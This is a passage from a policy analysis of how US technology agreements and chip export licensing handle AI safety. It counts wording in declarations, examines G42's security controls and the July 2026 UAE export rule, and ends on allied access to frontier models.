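Most of the texts that governments have signed with the United States are short and public, so their safety promises are fairly easy to check. The natural baseline is the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, held in England. The United States and China signed it, as did five of the six partners (Qatar did not). The declaration says that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or because developers fail to keep control of them. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration gives developers of such models a particularly strong responsibility for safety and names testing and evaluation as ways to meet it. It does not ask anyone to report incidents, and it creates no legal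 obligations.

The UK, Japan, India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia had therefore endorsed safety testing in words well before their American agreements. A later text that only repeated the point would not count as transmitting the norm to these five countries, though it might help to sustain it. The Bletchley Declaration was non-binding but still specific about dangers, so the later agreements could have been specific too.

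### Counting the words

The table covers four of the later agreements: the British and Japanese memorandums, the *Pax Silica Declaration* (the Government of Lithuania's copy) and the AI Opportunity statement (the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). The counts include titles, headings and institution names but exclude signature blocks. "Pro-innovation" counts as "innovation", but related words such as "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" do not count. Lengths are approximate.

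| Text | Words | "Safety" | "Security" | "Trusted" | "Innovation" | Testing, incident reporting or dangerous capabilities | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 | 1,950 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 17 | Evaluations, and understanding of the most advanced capabilities; no dangers named; no incident reporting | Expressly non-binding |
| US–Japan Technology Prosperity Deal, October 2025 | 1,400 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 11 | Understanding of advanced models; no safety testing or incident reporting | Expressly non-binding |
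| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 480 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 2 | None | No clause on legal force; statements of intent |
| AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | 380 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | None; "test" appears only as something builders should be able to do | No clause on legal force; statements of intent |

In the four texts, which total about 4,200 words, "safety" occurs twice and "innovation" 38 times. The British text uses "safety" in reference to nuclear power, and the Japanese text uses it in the name of Japan's AI Safety Institute. Word counts are crude, because a government could describe safety testing without using the word "safety", but searching for other terms gives a similar result. Neither "risk" nor "harm" occurs in any of the texts.

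"Security" has several meanings in these declarations. Only two of the ten British uses of the word are in the part about AI, and one of those is in the name of the AI Security Institute. Others concern nuclear power and "research security" (protecting universities and laboratories from spying and theft). In the Pax Silica Declaration, seven of the nine uses refer to economic, investment or supply-chain security. The governments were mostly writing about who owns and supplies things, which only partly overlaps with the security conditions that an export licence might impose on a data centre.

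The declarations apply "trusted" to suppliers, networks, ecosystems and partners. The AI Opportunity declaration also mentions "trusted AI models" but doesn't define them. Under its wording, a model could be trusted because its developer is American or because an independent laboratory has tested it.

Some phrases come closer to addressing safety. In the British memorandum, the US and UK plan to use their expertise in "metrology and evaluations" to encourage adoption and "advance our collective security". In the Japanese memorandum, the US and Japan commit to a "secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem" and to safeguarding children's digital wellbeing. The commitment on children is plainly about preventing harm to users, but the corresponding focus area covers education and preparation for work and includes no protective measure. The Pax Silica signatories recognise that "trustworthy systems"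 are essential to their mutual security and prosperity, then return to supply chains.

### What the safety institutes are asked to do

The clauses on the national institutes show most clearly what happened to the Bletchley agenda, because governments created the institutes to pursue it. The British and Japanese clauses are similar in structure but differ in important ways.

The memorandum published by the White House gives CAISI and UK AISI "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They are to work towards best practices in metrology and standards for AI models, improve "understanding of the most advanced model capabilities", and exchange staff. The wording no longer names the dangers, but the work could still cover them. For example, testing whether a new model helps people make a pathogen could reasonably count as improving understanding of advanced capabilities.

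The Japanese clause in the Cabinet Office of Japan's memorandum covers "advancing and refocusing" the partnership between CAISI and Japan's institute. The mission is now to promote AI innovation by "fostering a secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem". The institutes will again work on metrology and standards, but the standards are for industry. The institutes will also study "sector-specific applications" as well as advanced models. The stated purpose is to "drive continued AI adoption". The clause does not include an exchange of staff.

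*Metrology* is the science of measurement. For AI, it means finding out whether a test measures what it is supposed to, how much the score changes when someone repeats the test or rewords the questions, and whether two laboratories get the same result. Safety testing needs this work because two institutes may disagree about whether a model can break into a computer network, and they have to know whether the difference comes from the model or from how they ran the test.

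But metrology doesn't determine what to measure or what to do about the result. The same methods could measure how reliably a model helps a novice through the steps of making a nerve agent, or how accurately it fills in insurance forms. A safety norm needs someone to choose which dangerous ability to measure, decide how much of it is too much, and say what the developer must then do. Neither clause gives the institutes any of these tasks. The older partnership between the British and American institutes was more specific on at least one point. In April 2024 they said they intended to carry out at least one joint test of a publicly available model.

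The practical effect of "refocusing" therefore depends on which projects the institutes choose. If they measure dangerous capabilities, the new wording will have changed little except how they justify the work. Helping banks and hospitals compare products would also satisfy the Japanese clause, arguably better. The British clause leaves more room for measuring dangerous capabilities. This may be because UK AISI had already changed its name and emphasis seven months earlier, so American negotiators had less to refocus, but the drafts that would settle this are not public.

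### Signs of a common template

Official wording that closely follows an American text is one of the few kinds of evidence that can link a partner's position to its partnership with the US. The prosperity deals with the UK and Japan contain many examples. Both begin with the same recital about ushering in "the next Golden Age of Innovation", which sounds much more like President Trump than like British or Japanese civil servants. Both promote "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and exports of the "full stack" of AI technology, and both end their passages on research security with the hope of "a trusted ecosystem of innovation".

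The American side probably supplied the template, which the partners then adjusted. Michael Kratsios, who told the New Delhi summit that governments should reject global governance of AI, signed the Japanese memorandum for the United States. The British text keeps references to evaluations and advanced capabilities. The Japanese text includes a clause on understanding each other's guidelines for AI development, "with the goal of harmonizing practices as applicable". This could in principle lead either country to adopt the other's safety practices, but it could equally be used to loosen Japanese guidance.

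In the British memorandum, the two governments also intend to strengthen security at universities and research organisations, including by "leading allies and partners to adopt similarly rigorous practices". In the Japanese version, they intend only to "share" such practices with allies. Both clauses are about spreading practices that protect research from theft, and neither memorandum has an equivalent clause about testing AI models.

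### From Pax Silica to the San Francisco Declaration

A brief phrase in the original Pax Silica declaration of December 2025 has grown into a programme of work. The declaration has one sentence on cooperating to protect "sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from undue access, influence, or control", and it does not define any of these terms. A month later Jacob Helberg argued that partners had to agree on what counted as sensitive and critical, and on 15 November 2026 the United States and nine others did so in the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity.

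Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, describes two categories in the declaration. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that AI supply chains need. They qualify if their theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors could bring a military or intelligence advantage, create undue economic leverage, or endanger national or economic security. Critical infrastructure covers ports, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The declaration uses "Super Intelligence" (SI), the US government's name for AI in general since an executive order of September 2026, so the term does not mean that the ten governments were discussing machines more capable than people.

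This text mentions risk and harm again, but in ANI's account both come from outsiders, such as a thief who takes a design, a hostile company that gains control of a port, or someone who reads data passing through a network. Neither term covers an AI system that behaves dangerously in the hands of its lawful owner. Infrastructure is a partial exception, because an attack on a power grid would be a concern whether or not the attackers had used AI.

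The signatories proposed five working groups:

- pro-innovation policy frameworks
- adoption of AI in important sectors of the economy
- supply-chain cooperation across the whole range of AI technology, from minerals to applications
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security
- AI security and resilience

Safety work would fit most easily in the group on security and resilience. Its members could, for example, warn each other about models that are unusually good at breaking into industrial control systems, such as those used in ports. The group on policy frameworks could also discuss testing, but its name, which repeats a phrase from the British and Japanese memorandums, suggests that members will mostly talk about removing obstacles. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) finds that the declaration leaves open how governments will implement their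 commitments. Nobody has yet announced a model-testing programme for any of the groups.

### What has legal force

None of the four texts in the table contains the word "shall", the usual sign in English that a treaty creates a duty. The two Pax Silica texts, unlike the prosperity deals, have no clause denying legal force, so the signatories' intent has to be judged from the wording, which strongly suggests that they did not mean to bind themselves.

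The two prosperity deals are non-binding, but they differ more in the deadlines and meetings they set. The British memorandum provides for a working group of ministers within six months and a formal review every year, but both periods start only when it becomes operative, which the American pause put in doubt. The Japanese memorandum took effect as soon as both sides had signed it, but it has no working group, review or timetable. Once the British deal was running, a British official who wanted to revive joint work on advanced capabilities would at least have a forum to raise it in, while a Japanese official would have to rely on ordinary contacts between the institutes.

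The firmest promise in the Pax Silica Declaration is that its signatories "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of technology shaping the AI economy. This commits them only to try, and the declaration doesn't say who decides which partners are trusted or what happens to a partner that is no longer trusted. The promise would still matter a great deal to a government with no frontier developers and few chips of its own.

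Funding is also uncertain. According to Bureaucracy Times, the State Department announced in March 2026 that it planned to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica Fund, but the outlet could not establish how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. In August the department invited bids of up to $50 million for the "Silicon Highway", the cargo scheme that starts in Panama, but the competition's public listing gave total funding as $0. The Senate Appropriations Committee has called for a strategy on Pax Silica, though in explanatory material that may not bind the department.

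The Silicon Highway is an AI system, and it raises small but real safety questions. It would combine customs declarations, manifests and shipping records to judge how risky a cargo is, and would influence which shipments get faster treatment. Someone has to check how accurate those judgments are, and exporters need a way to correct mistakes. The department's guidance to applicants covers conflicts of interest and technical standards but does not settle all of the final safeguards. The Pax Silica governments could easily have agreed on a testing requirement here, since they would be the customers and would not need to regulate anyone.

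### What the signatories said

Japan's public statements are almost entirely about economic security. When Japan signed the Pax Silica Declaration, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it attached high importance to promoting economic security with its partners. Japan also welcomed and supported the new initiative in a joint statement with the United States on the eve of the ceremony. The ministry's account of the June 2026 meeting, *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), describes the AI Opportunity statement as a shared understanding about promoting innovation and cooperation on AI.

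The British government has said less. In an article for Labour Outlook, a left-wing website, Steve Howell (2026) complains that he could find only one reference to Pax Silica in Parliament, a written question in January 2026 in which the Labour MP Liam Byrne asked whether the government planned to support and fund the initiative. The Foreign Office replied that the UK had signed the declaration and that "no financial contribution has been made". Howell is hostile to the project and calls this box-ticking, but the reply suggests that ministers did not regard the signature as a large commitment.

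Most of the available comment on AI policy at the signing in India comes from the American side. News On Air's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026), from India's public broadcaster, reports that Helberg said both countries were affirming a pro-innovation approach to AI and that the partnership would counter efforts to constrain technological progress. The two governments issued a bilateral AI Opportunity statement that month, and the 35-party text of June reused its name. Helberg had an interest in presenting India as a convert to his position, so his words are weak evidence of what Indian ministers believed.

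### From words to norms

The declarations do not necessarily mean that the partners have given up on AI safety, for several reasons. The first is that governments discuss different subjects in different places, and a declaration on minerals and semiconductors is not the usual place to explain how to test a model for biological dangers. The EU, for example, already had the AI Act, a much more extensive law on AI than any of the six partners had, when the European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026. That declaration does not contain the word "safety". The act's enforcement has been delayed, but the declaration did not cause the delay, because the EU signed it afterwards.

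India joined Pax Silica in the same week that it hosted the AI Impact Summit. In the summit's New Delhi Declaration, dozens of governments, including those of the United States and China, called for secure, trustworthy and robust AI, but relied on voluntary measures. A year earlier, India had signed the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit, which also used the word "safe". India has therefore endorsed some documents that would appeal to safety researchers and others that would appeal to Helberg.

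This explanation works less well for the prosperity deals and the AI Opportunity statement. The deals have clauses about the institutes that test models, so dangerous capabilities were already under discussion. The AI Opportunity statement has a paragraph on regulation, in which the signatories chose to describe good regulation as "pro-innovation" and "pro-growth". They could have added half a sentence on testing without undermining that message. In these texts the omission looks deliberate, at least on the American side.

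Partners may also sign things they care little about to keep their access to technology or stay on good terms with Washington. Asia Times argues that joining Pax Silica was a way for Japan and South Korea to keep the Trump administration happy, and that it also suited their own semiconductor projects. On the day of the first summit, the Japanese press reported that about 20 more companies were considering investments in Rapidus, the chipmaker building a plant near Sapporo. A government with those motives might sign almost any vague paragraph on AI policy, so its signature is weak evidence that it has changed its mind on safety or come to share the administration's preference for light regulation.

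The UK shifted from the language of safety to that of opportunity and security before the Technology Prosperity Deal, so the deal can't have caused the shift. In February 2025, seven months before the deal, the UK joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration, which 60 countries had accepted. The British government said that the text "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security", BusinessCloud reports. Ministers may have been trying to please Washington in advance, or they may simply have wanted economic growth and agreed with the Americans on this point.

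The AI Opportunity statement is the text most likely to have spread a norm, because 35 governments signed a common position on how to regulate AI. Readers disagree about how strong that position is. *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The Japanese foreign ministry's milder summary is closer to the text, in which the signatories never mention strict regulation and only "aim to champion" a pro-growth environment. A finance minister who dislikes a proposed testing law could quote the statement against it. The law's supporters could answer that reliable tests help people to trust AI and therefore to buy it, and nothing in the text contradicts this.

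## Security conditions on chip exports

BIS can attach conditions to a chip export only if the sale needs a licence. Of the six partners, only the three Gulf states have ever needed one for ordinary purchases of advanced AI chips.

### Who needed a licence

American export rules sort countries into overlapping groups. Since late 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send top-end AI chips to any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless it also belongs to a favoured group such as A:5. Group D:5 covers countries under American arms embargoes, including China, and D:4 covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were all in D:4, so exporters needed a licence to sell them these chips. They didn't need one for the UK, Japan or India, which were in A:5.

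A second requirement depends on who owns the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply any company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, wherever its data centre is. Exporters therefore need a licence to supply chips to a Chinese-owned data centre in Mumbai, but not to an Indian-owned one there.

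The AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have extended this system to the whole world by requiring a licence for top-end chips everywhere. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes exceptions for 18 allies and partners, including the UK and Japan, and for small amounts of computing power. Export Compliance Daily reported that most other countries, including India and the Gulf states, faced a national cap on chips. Data centre operators that met strict security conditions could apply for advance approval. Even a British or Japanese company might have accepted these conditions, because one version of the approval would have let it build data centres around the world.

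Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS went back to the older requirements. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS had not completed the notifications its non-enforcement policy required, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

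| Partner | Licence needed before January 2025? | Under the Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK, Japan | No | No, exempt as close allies | No |
| India | No | Yes, except for small orders | No |
| UAE | Yes | Yes, except for small orders | Yes, except for buyers that BIS has approved by name |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar | Yes | Yes, except for small orders | Yes |

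The table covers buyers without owners from China or other D:5 countries. Washington came close to having a licence to which it could attach conditions for India only under the Diffusion Rule. For the UK and Japan, it would have needed another form of pressure.

Joining an American partnership does not exempt a country either. In November 2026 BIS added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the Commerce Secretary judged that they posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, had signed the San Francisco Declaration that same week.

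### How G42 became an approved customer

The UAE is the best test of what licences can achieve, because the Emirati company G42 wanted many chips and had close ties to China. G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). The new licence requirement took effect that month. G42's partnership with Microsoft, which included an unpublished assurance agreement, followed in April 2024.

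In a 2025 account of its investments in the UAE, Microsoft says that agreement covers cybersecurity and physical security, export controls, data protection, "responsible AI" and checks on customers' identities. Only responsible AI is clearly related to safety. When it announced the partnership, Microsoft (2024) said that both companies would comply with American and international laws on responsible AI, among other subjects. The United States had no general AI law at the time, so the practical requirements must come from standards in the contract itself. Those might cover dangerous capabilities, or only more familiar concerns such as privacy and bias.

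The licences themselves clearly changed what Microsoft did. It says it won approvals from the Biden administration largely because of the substantial work it did to meet their cybersecurity and national security conditions. Those approvals let it install the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved another 60,400 A100 equivalents under "updated and stringent technology safeguards". (The number of physical chips was much smaller, because the newer GB300 does the work of several A100s.)

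The US-UAE agreement of May 2025 was much vaguer. It provided for a one-gigawatt data centre within a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department said the project would meet "robust US security standards" and include efforts to "responsibly deploy AI infrastructure", according to Export Compliance Daily's *New US-UAE AI Partnership Will Ensure Protection of Critical Tech, Commerce Says* (2025). A working group was to monitor progress.

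Two weeks later, the Emirati ambassador in Washington said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) that approved Emirati organisations would keep American technology in a "Regulated Technology Environment", G42's compliance system for controlled chips.

### Inside the Regulated Technology Environment

Semafor reports that G42's data centres in the UAE are physically secured and use only hardware from Western countries, to avoid a Chinese back door. The servers are physically separate from the cameras and cooling equipment, so that an attacker who takes over a cooling unit can't reach the servers through it. G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work at the sites.

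The servers use encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. G42 says its controls also align with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of protections for American federal computer systems. This is a weaker claim than saying they passed an assessment. Staff need authorisation to access the systems, which log user activity and keep regulated work separate.

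G42 also monitors how customers use the chips. According to Semafor, it can watch in real time for changes in computing load that might suggest a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. This monitoring is the most useful feature for AI safety, but no published rule requires G42 to report a large training run to a safety institute.

Al Otaiba promised that outsiders would check the company's work through regular audits, third-party validation and "active oversight by both nations' governments". BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who could help with these checks. The public does not know who the auditors are, how often they visit, what they have found or what G42 must do if it fails an audit.

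In February 2026, G42 proposed a further safeguard, which it calls a "common operating picture", to give continuous, verifiable information on where each American chip is, who controls it and whether its use is authorised. G42 also intends to track computing work cryptographically, down to individual "tokens", but its announcement doesn't make clear whether these are the units of text that a model processes or a kind of digital credential. Jacob Helberg said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. The UAE Embassy has since written about the common operating picture as if it already worked, but in the spring of 2026 the State Department still described it as something G42 and its American partners were exploring.

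### The approvals of November 2025

Meeting security standards was not enough for G42 to get chips. Semafor reports that by October 2025 the company already met industry standards and had few improvements left to offer. The Commerce Department nevertheless approved exports only to American companies operating in the UAE, after the Emiratis had agreed to make matching investments in the United States. G42 reportedly received no chips in that round.

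In November the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and to Saudi Arabia's Humain, each of which could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list any. It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that officials were still working out the details, a complaint Chavez had made about earlier deals. A G42 press release distributed by Medianet (2025) said that the Regulated Technology Environment would govern the chips and had approval under BIS guidelines.

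After American and Emirati officials met in a working group on 26 March 2026, the State Department reaffirmed "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). It also acknowledged G42's progress with its compliance system. The statement is among the clearest official descriptions of the bargain, and the condition it attaches to chip access is security.

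The table sorts the known requirements by the harm they address.

| Requirement | Origin | Type | What remains unpublished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obey US export law and prevent diversion | Microsoft–G42 agreement | Security | Full text and penalties |
| Lock down buildings, separate systems, screen staff, avoid Chinese hardware | Regulated Technology Environment | Security | Which measures the licences require |
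| Check customers' identities | Microsoft–G42 agreement and G42's own system | Mainly security, though it could also keep out criminals | Grounds for refusing a customer |
| Watch for unusually large training runs | G42's own system | Security, with a possible safety use | Thresholds and who receives the alerts |
| Audits, outside validation and government oversight | Regulated Technology Environment | Security | Auditors, frequency and results |
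| "Responsible AI" | Microsoft–G42 agreement | Possibly safety | Any specific duty |
| "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" | November 2025 approvals | Security, from the name | All the terms |

None of the published rules requires anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities. US law generally keeps licence terms confidential, so an unpublished licence could contain such a requirement. But this seems unlikely, because officials have readily publicised the security terms in general language and had good reason to do the same for a safety term.

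G42 has a safety framework for its most advanced models, but G42 (2025) attributes it to commitments the company made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, not to a chip licence.

### War in the Gulf

The Regulated Technology Environment screens staff and encrypts servers, but it was not built to protect data centres from attacks like those in the war with Iran. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE early in the war, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in July, when Iranian missiles struck its sites in Bahrain again. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi in a video.

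The attacks also weakened the business case for building in the Gulf. Before the war, a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months to connect, slightly less than the usual two years in the United States. An analysis in Just Security estimated that returns in the UAE would probably fall below American ones if the war delayed construction by six months, raised building costs other than computing equipment by 10 per cent, and added an annual insurance premium of 0.5 per cent of capital spending. It described these assumptions as relatively conservative. Satellite images suggested that work on the Stargate campus was nevertheless continuing.

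At the same time the war made the UAE more valuable to Washington as a military partner, and this soon affected the export rules.

### What the July 2026 rule changed

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of D:4 and the related group for chemical and biological weapons, and into A:5, which includes the UK, Japan and India. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) disputes press coverage suggesting that the whole country could now buy advanced chips freely, pointing out that the new privileges depend on BIS approving each recipient by name. Just Security, by contrast, wrote that G42 could now buy chips without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments.

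Both are right, about different buyers. The rule's text in the Federal Register keeps the licence requirement for AI chips going to the UAE, despite the move to A:5, and then exempts the recipients listed in a new annex called Supplement No. 8. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user of the chips are on the list, which has three parts:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
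- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Just Security's reading is correct for these buyers. The entry for G42 sets no limit on the number of chips, requires no audit or report, and does not mention the Regulated Technology Environment. G42 may well keep that system running, and its contract with Microsoft does not depend on the licence requirement. But BIS can no longer attach conditions to each new shipment. BIS expected the rule to reduce licence applications for all kinds of goods by a total of about 50 a year.

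The law firms' account is correct for everyone else in the UAE. Other Emirati companies still need a licence, or can ask BIS to add them to the list. The Commerce Secretary decides these requests within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Defense and Energy departments, which BIS normally consults on licences. MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm, also needs licences, but BIS has said it intends to review MGX's applications favourably.

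G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep it if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define this phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, according to Just Security. American ownership would give Washington more oversight of the company but would not by itself restore the audits or create any duty to test models.

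### Can Chinese companies still rent the chips?

A company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting computing power over the internet. Just Security warned that the July rule had removed limits on Chinese access to Emirati data centres, because those limits had been in licences that no longer applied.

That was somewhat overstated even in July, because approval under Supplement No. 8 does not override part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts sales based on who the buyer is and how they will use the goods. A Chinese-owned data centre in Dubai would still need a licence for its chips, and a BIS rule issued in January (Federal Register, 2026) kept a presumption that officials would refuse it. Covington explains that exporters also needed a licence if they knew that someone would use the chips to train a model for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.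 This last control addresses a harm that AI could cause, but only when certain foreign users have the model.

Ordinary commercial rentals of computing power were harder to stop. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a new rule for remote access in November, so it evidently did not think existing rules were enough, even though the July rule's requirement that every end user be on the list might seem to exclude Chinese cloud customers. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the aim is to make it harder for companies from China and other embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips in overseas data centres.

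The new control applies worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed that accounts for numerical precision. By Nvidia's published specifications, that is roughly 760 of its H100 chips, or fewer of the newer ones. Operators must add linked data centres together, and a later change of use also counts. Those already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops, are exempt.

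BIS put this control in part 744, so it should also apply to G42 and the other listed buyers. It therefore replaces much of what the July rule removed, but Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts, and enforcement depends on what exporters know about their customers. BIS also warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, which gives it a way to pressure the UAE without a licence.

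### How much computing is involved

The licence conditions applied to very little of what the UAE plans to build. The November 2025 approval covered 35,000 chips, which Just Security estimates would fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts. At that rate, a five-gigawatt campus would hold about 1.75 million chips, so the approval covered 2 per cent of them. As of July 2026, Just Security could find evidence only that G42 had received a "first batch" of unknown size.

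These figures are rough, because newer chips use different amounts of power and American companies will run much of the campus. Middle East Eye reports an earlier plan to give 400,000 chips to American-managed data centres and projects and 100,000 to G42. If G42 received the 100,000 chips a year that Just Security says it had sought, it would need more than 17 years to fill the campus by itself.

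Because the scale was small, the conditions were never properly tested, and nobody could see whether audits and monitoring would work across hundreds of thousands of chips. The United States also gave up most of its bargaining power before most of the chips had been delivered.

### What the leverage achieved

The best evidence that leverage worked comes from a G42 spokesperson, who told Semafor that the company's security measures were "built specifically to meet and exceed license conditions". Companies rarely say so plainly that a licence led to a practice. Microsoft's account of its own licences also suggests that leverage worked, and the timing of G42's break with Chinese firms is consistent with this.

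The licences were probably not the only reason G42 built secure systems. Semafor traces the systems partly to Emirati worries about a 2018 American law that can require companies such as Microsoft to hand over data they hold abroad. Chinese law creates a similar risk. G42 therefore had its own reasons to protect its data centres, including from American courts. US lawmakers were also scrutinising its Chinese connections.

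There is also good evidence that Washington later traded away its leverage. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department approved the November 2025 sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges. BIS praised Emirati export controls when it explained the July rule, but it also cited the country's help during Operation Epic Fury (the American campaign against Iran) and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connects the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments in return.

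Critics also point to the Trump family's financial interests. Before the November approvals, the UAE's national security adviser, who chairs G42, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the Trump and Witkoff families, according to Just Security. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX used that venture's digital currency to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule.

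In remarks that MEXC republished, Helberg said it was "totally not true" that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have got, "because we want to export AI chips". This is a reasonable answer to the charge of favouritism, but it weakens the case that the US had leverage. If the administration wanted to sell the chips anyway, its threat to withhold them was not very credible, and under Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's model it could expect to get little in exchange.

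The two claims are mostly about different periods. From 2023 to about mid-2025, the prospect of chips helped move G42 away from China and towards American security practices. After that, G42's compliance mattered less to the outcome than money and the war. No safety requirement is known from either period. The months before the November approvals were probably the best opportunity for one, since G42 badly wanted chips, had run out of security improvements to offer and already had a safety framework that a licence could have referred to.

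The partnership may still spread its practices for guarding chips. G42 offers its system as a model for other Pax Silica countries, and Morgan Lewis expects such measures to shape what American officials ask of other companies in the region.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia remains under the older system, so BIS can still attach conditions to each sale there. Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025, according to Just Security, but its licence terms, like G42's, are secret. In October 2026 Humain expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, of which 50 will serve an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At 350 chips per megawatt, the expansion would cover about 29,000 chips, close to the limit of the November 2025 approval. Humain has talked about 600,000 chips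 over three years, which would need about 1.7 gigawatts.

Just Security expects Saudi Arabia to ask for the same treatment as the UAE, and Morgan Lewis thinks the July rule will be the template for such requests. A Saudi rule might begin with the same kind of list. American officials could make testing a condition of joining that list, as they could have done with G42.

Qatar has fewer visible gains from its cooperation. Signing the two Pax Silica texts did not change its position under the export rules. The Commerce Department's November 2025 announcement did not include a Qatari company. If BIS has approved sales to Qatar since then, the terms would normally be confidential.

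## American control over allied access to frontier models

Washington can withdraw foreign access to an American frontier model much more easily than it can take back exported chips, because the model usually runs on computers its developer controls and foreign users reach it over the internet. Allied governments saw access to Anthropic's Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026.

### Who could use Mythos Preview

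Access had already been an issue two months earlier, in April, when Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview publicly because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead let selected organisations use the model, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to repair their own systems before attackers had a similar model. UK AISI, one of the few foreign bodies with early access, found that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), and Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work.

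Japan's access came through the US Treasury. On 12 May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would get the model within two weeks, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. Three weeks later, on 2 June, Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026) announced that the government and some financial institutions were taking part, and that the two countries had agreed to coordinate the timing of the announcement. The US government already had some say in which foreigners received the model before it used any legal power over access, since a cabinet member had promised a delivery date for a private company's model.

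The expansion that included Japan reached about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic also offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation. India had asked for access but was still waiting.

### The suspension of June 2026

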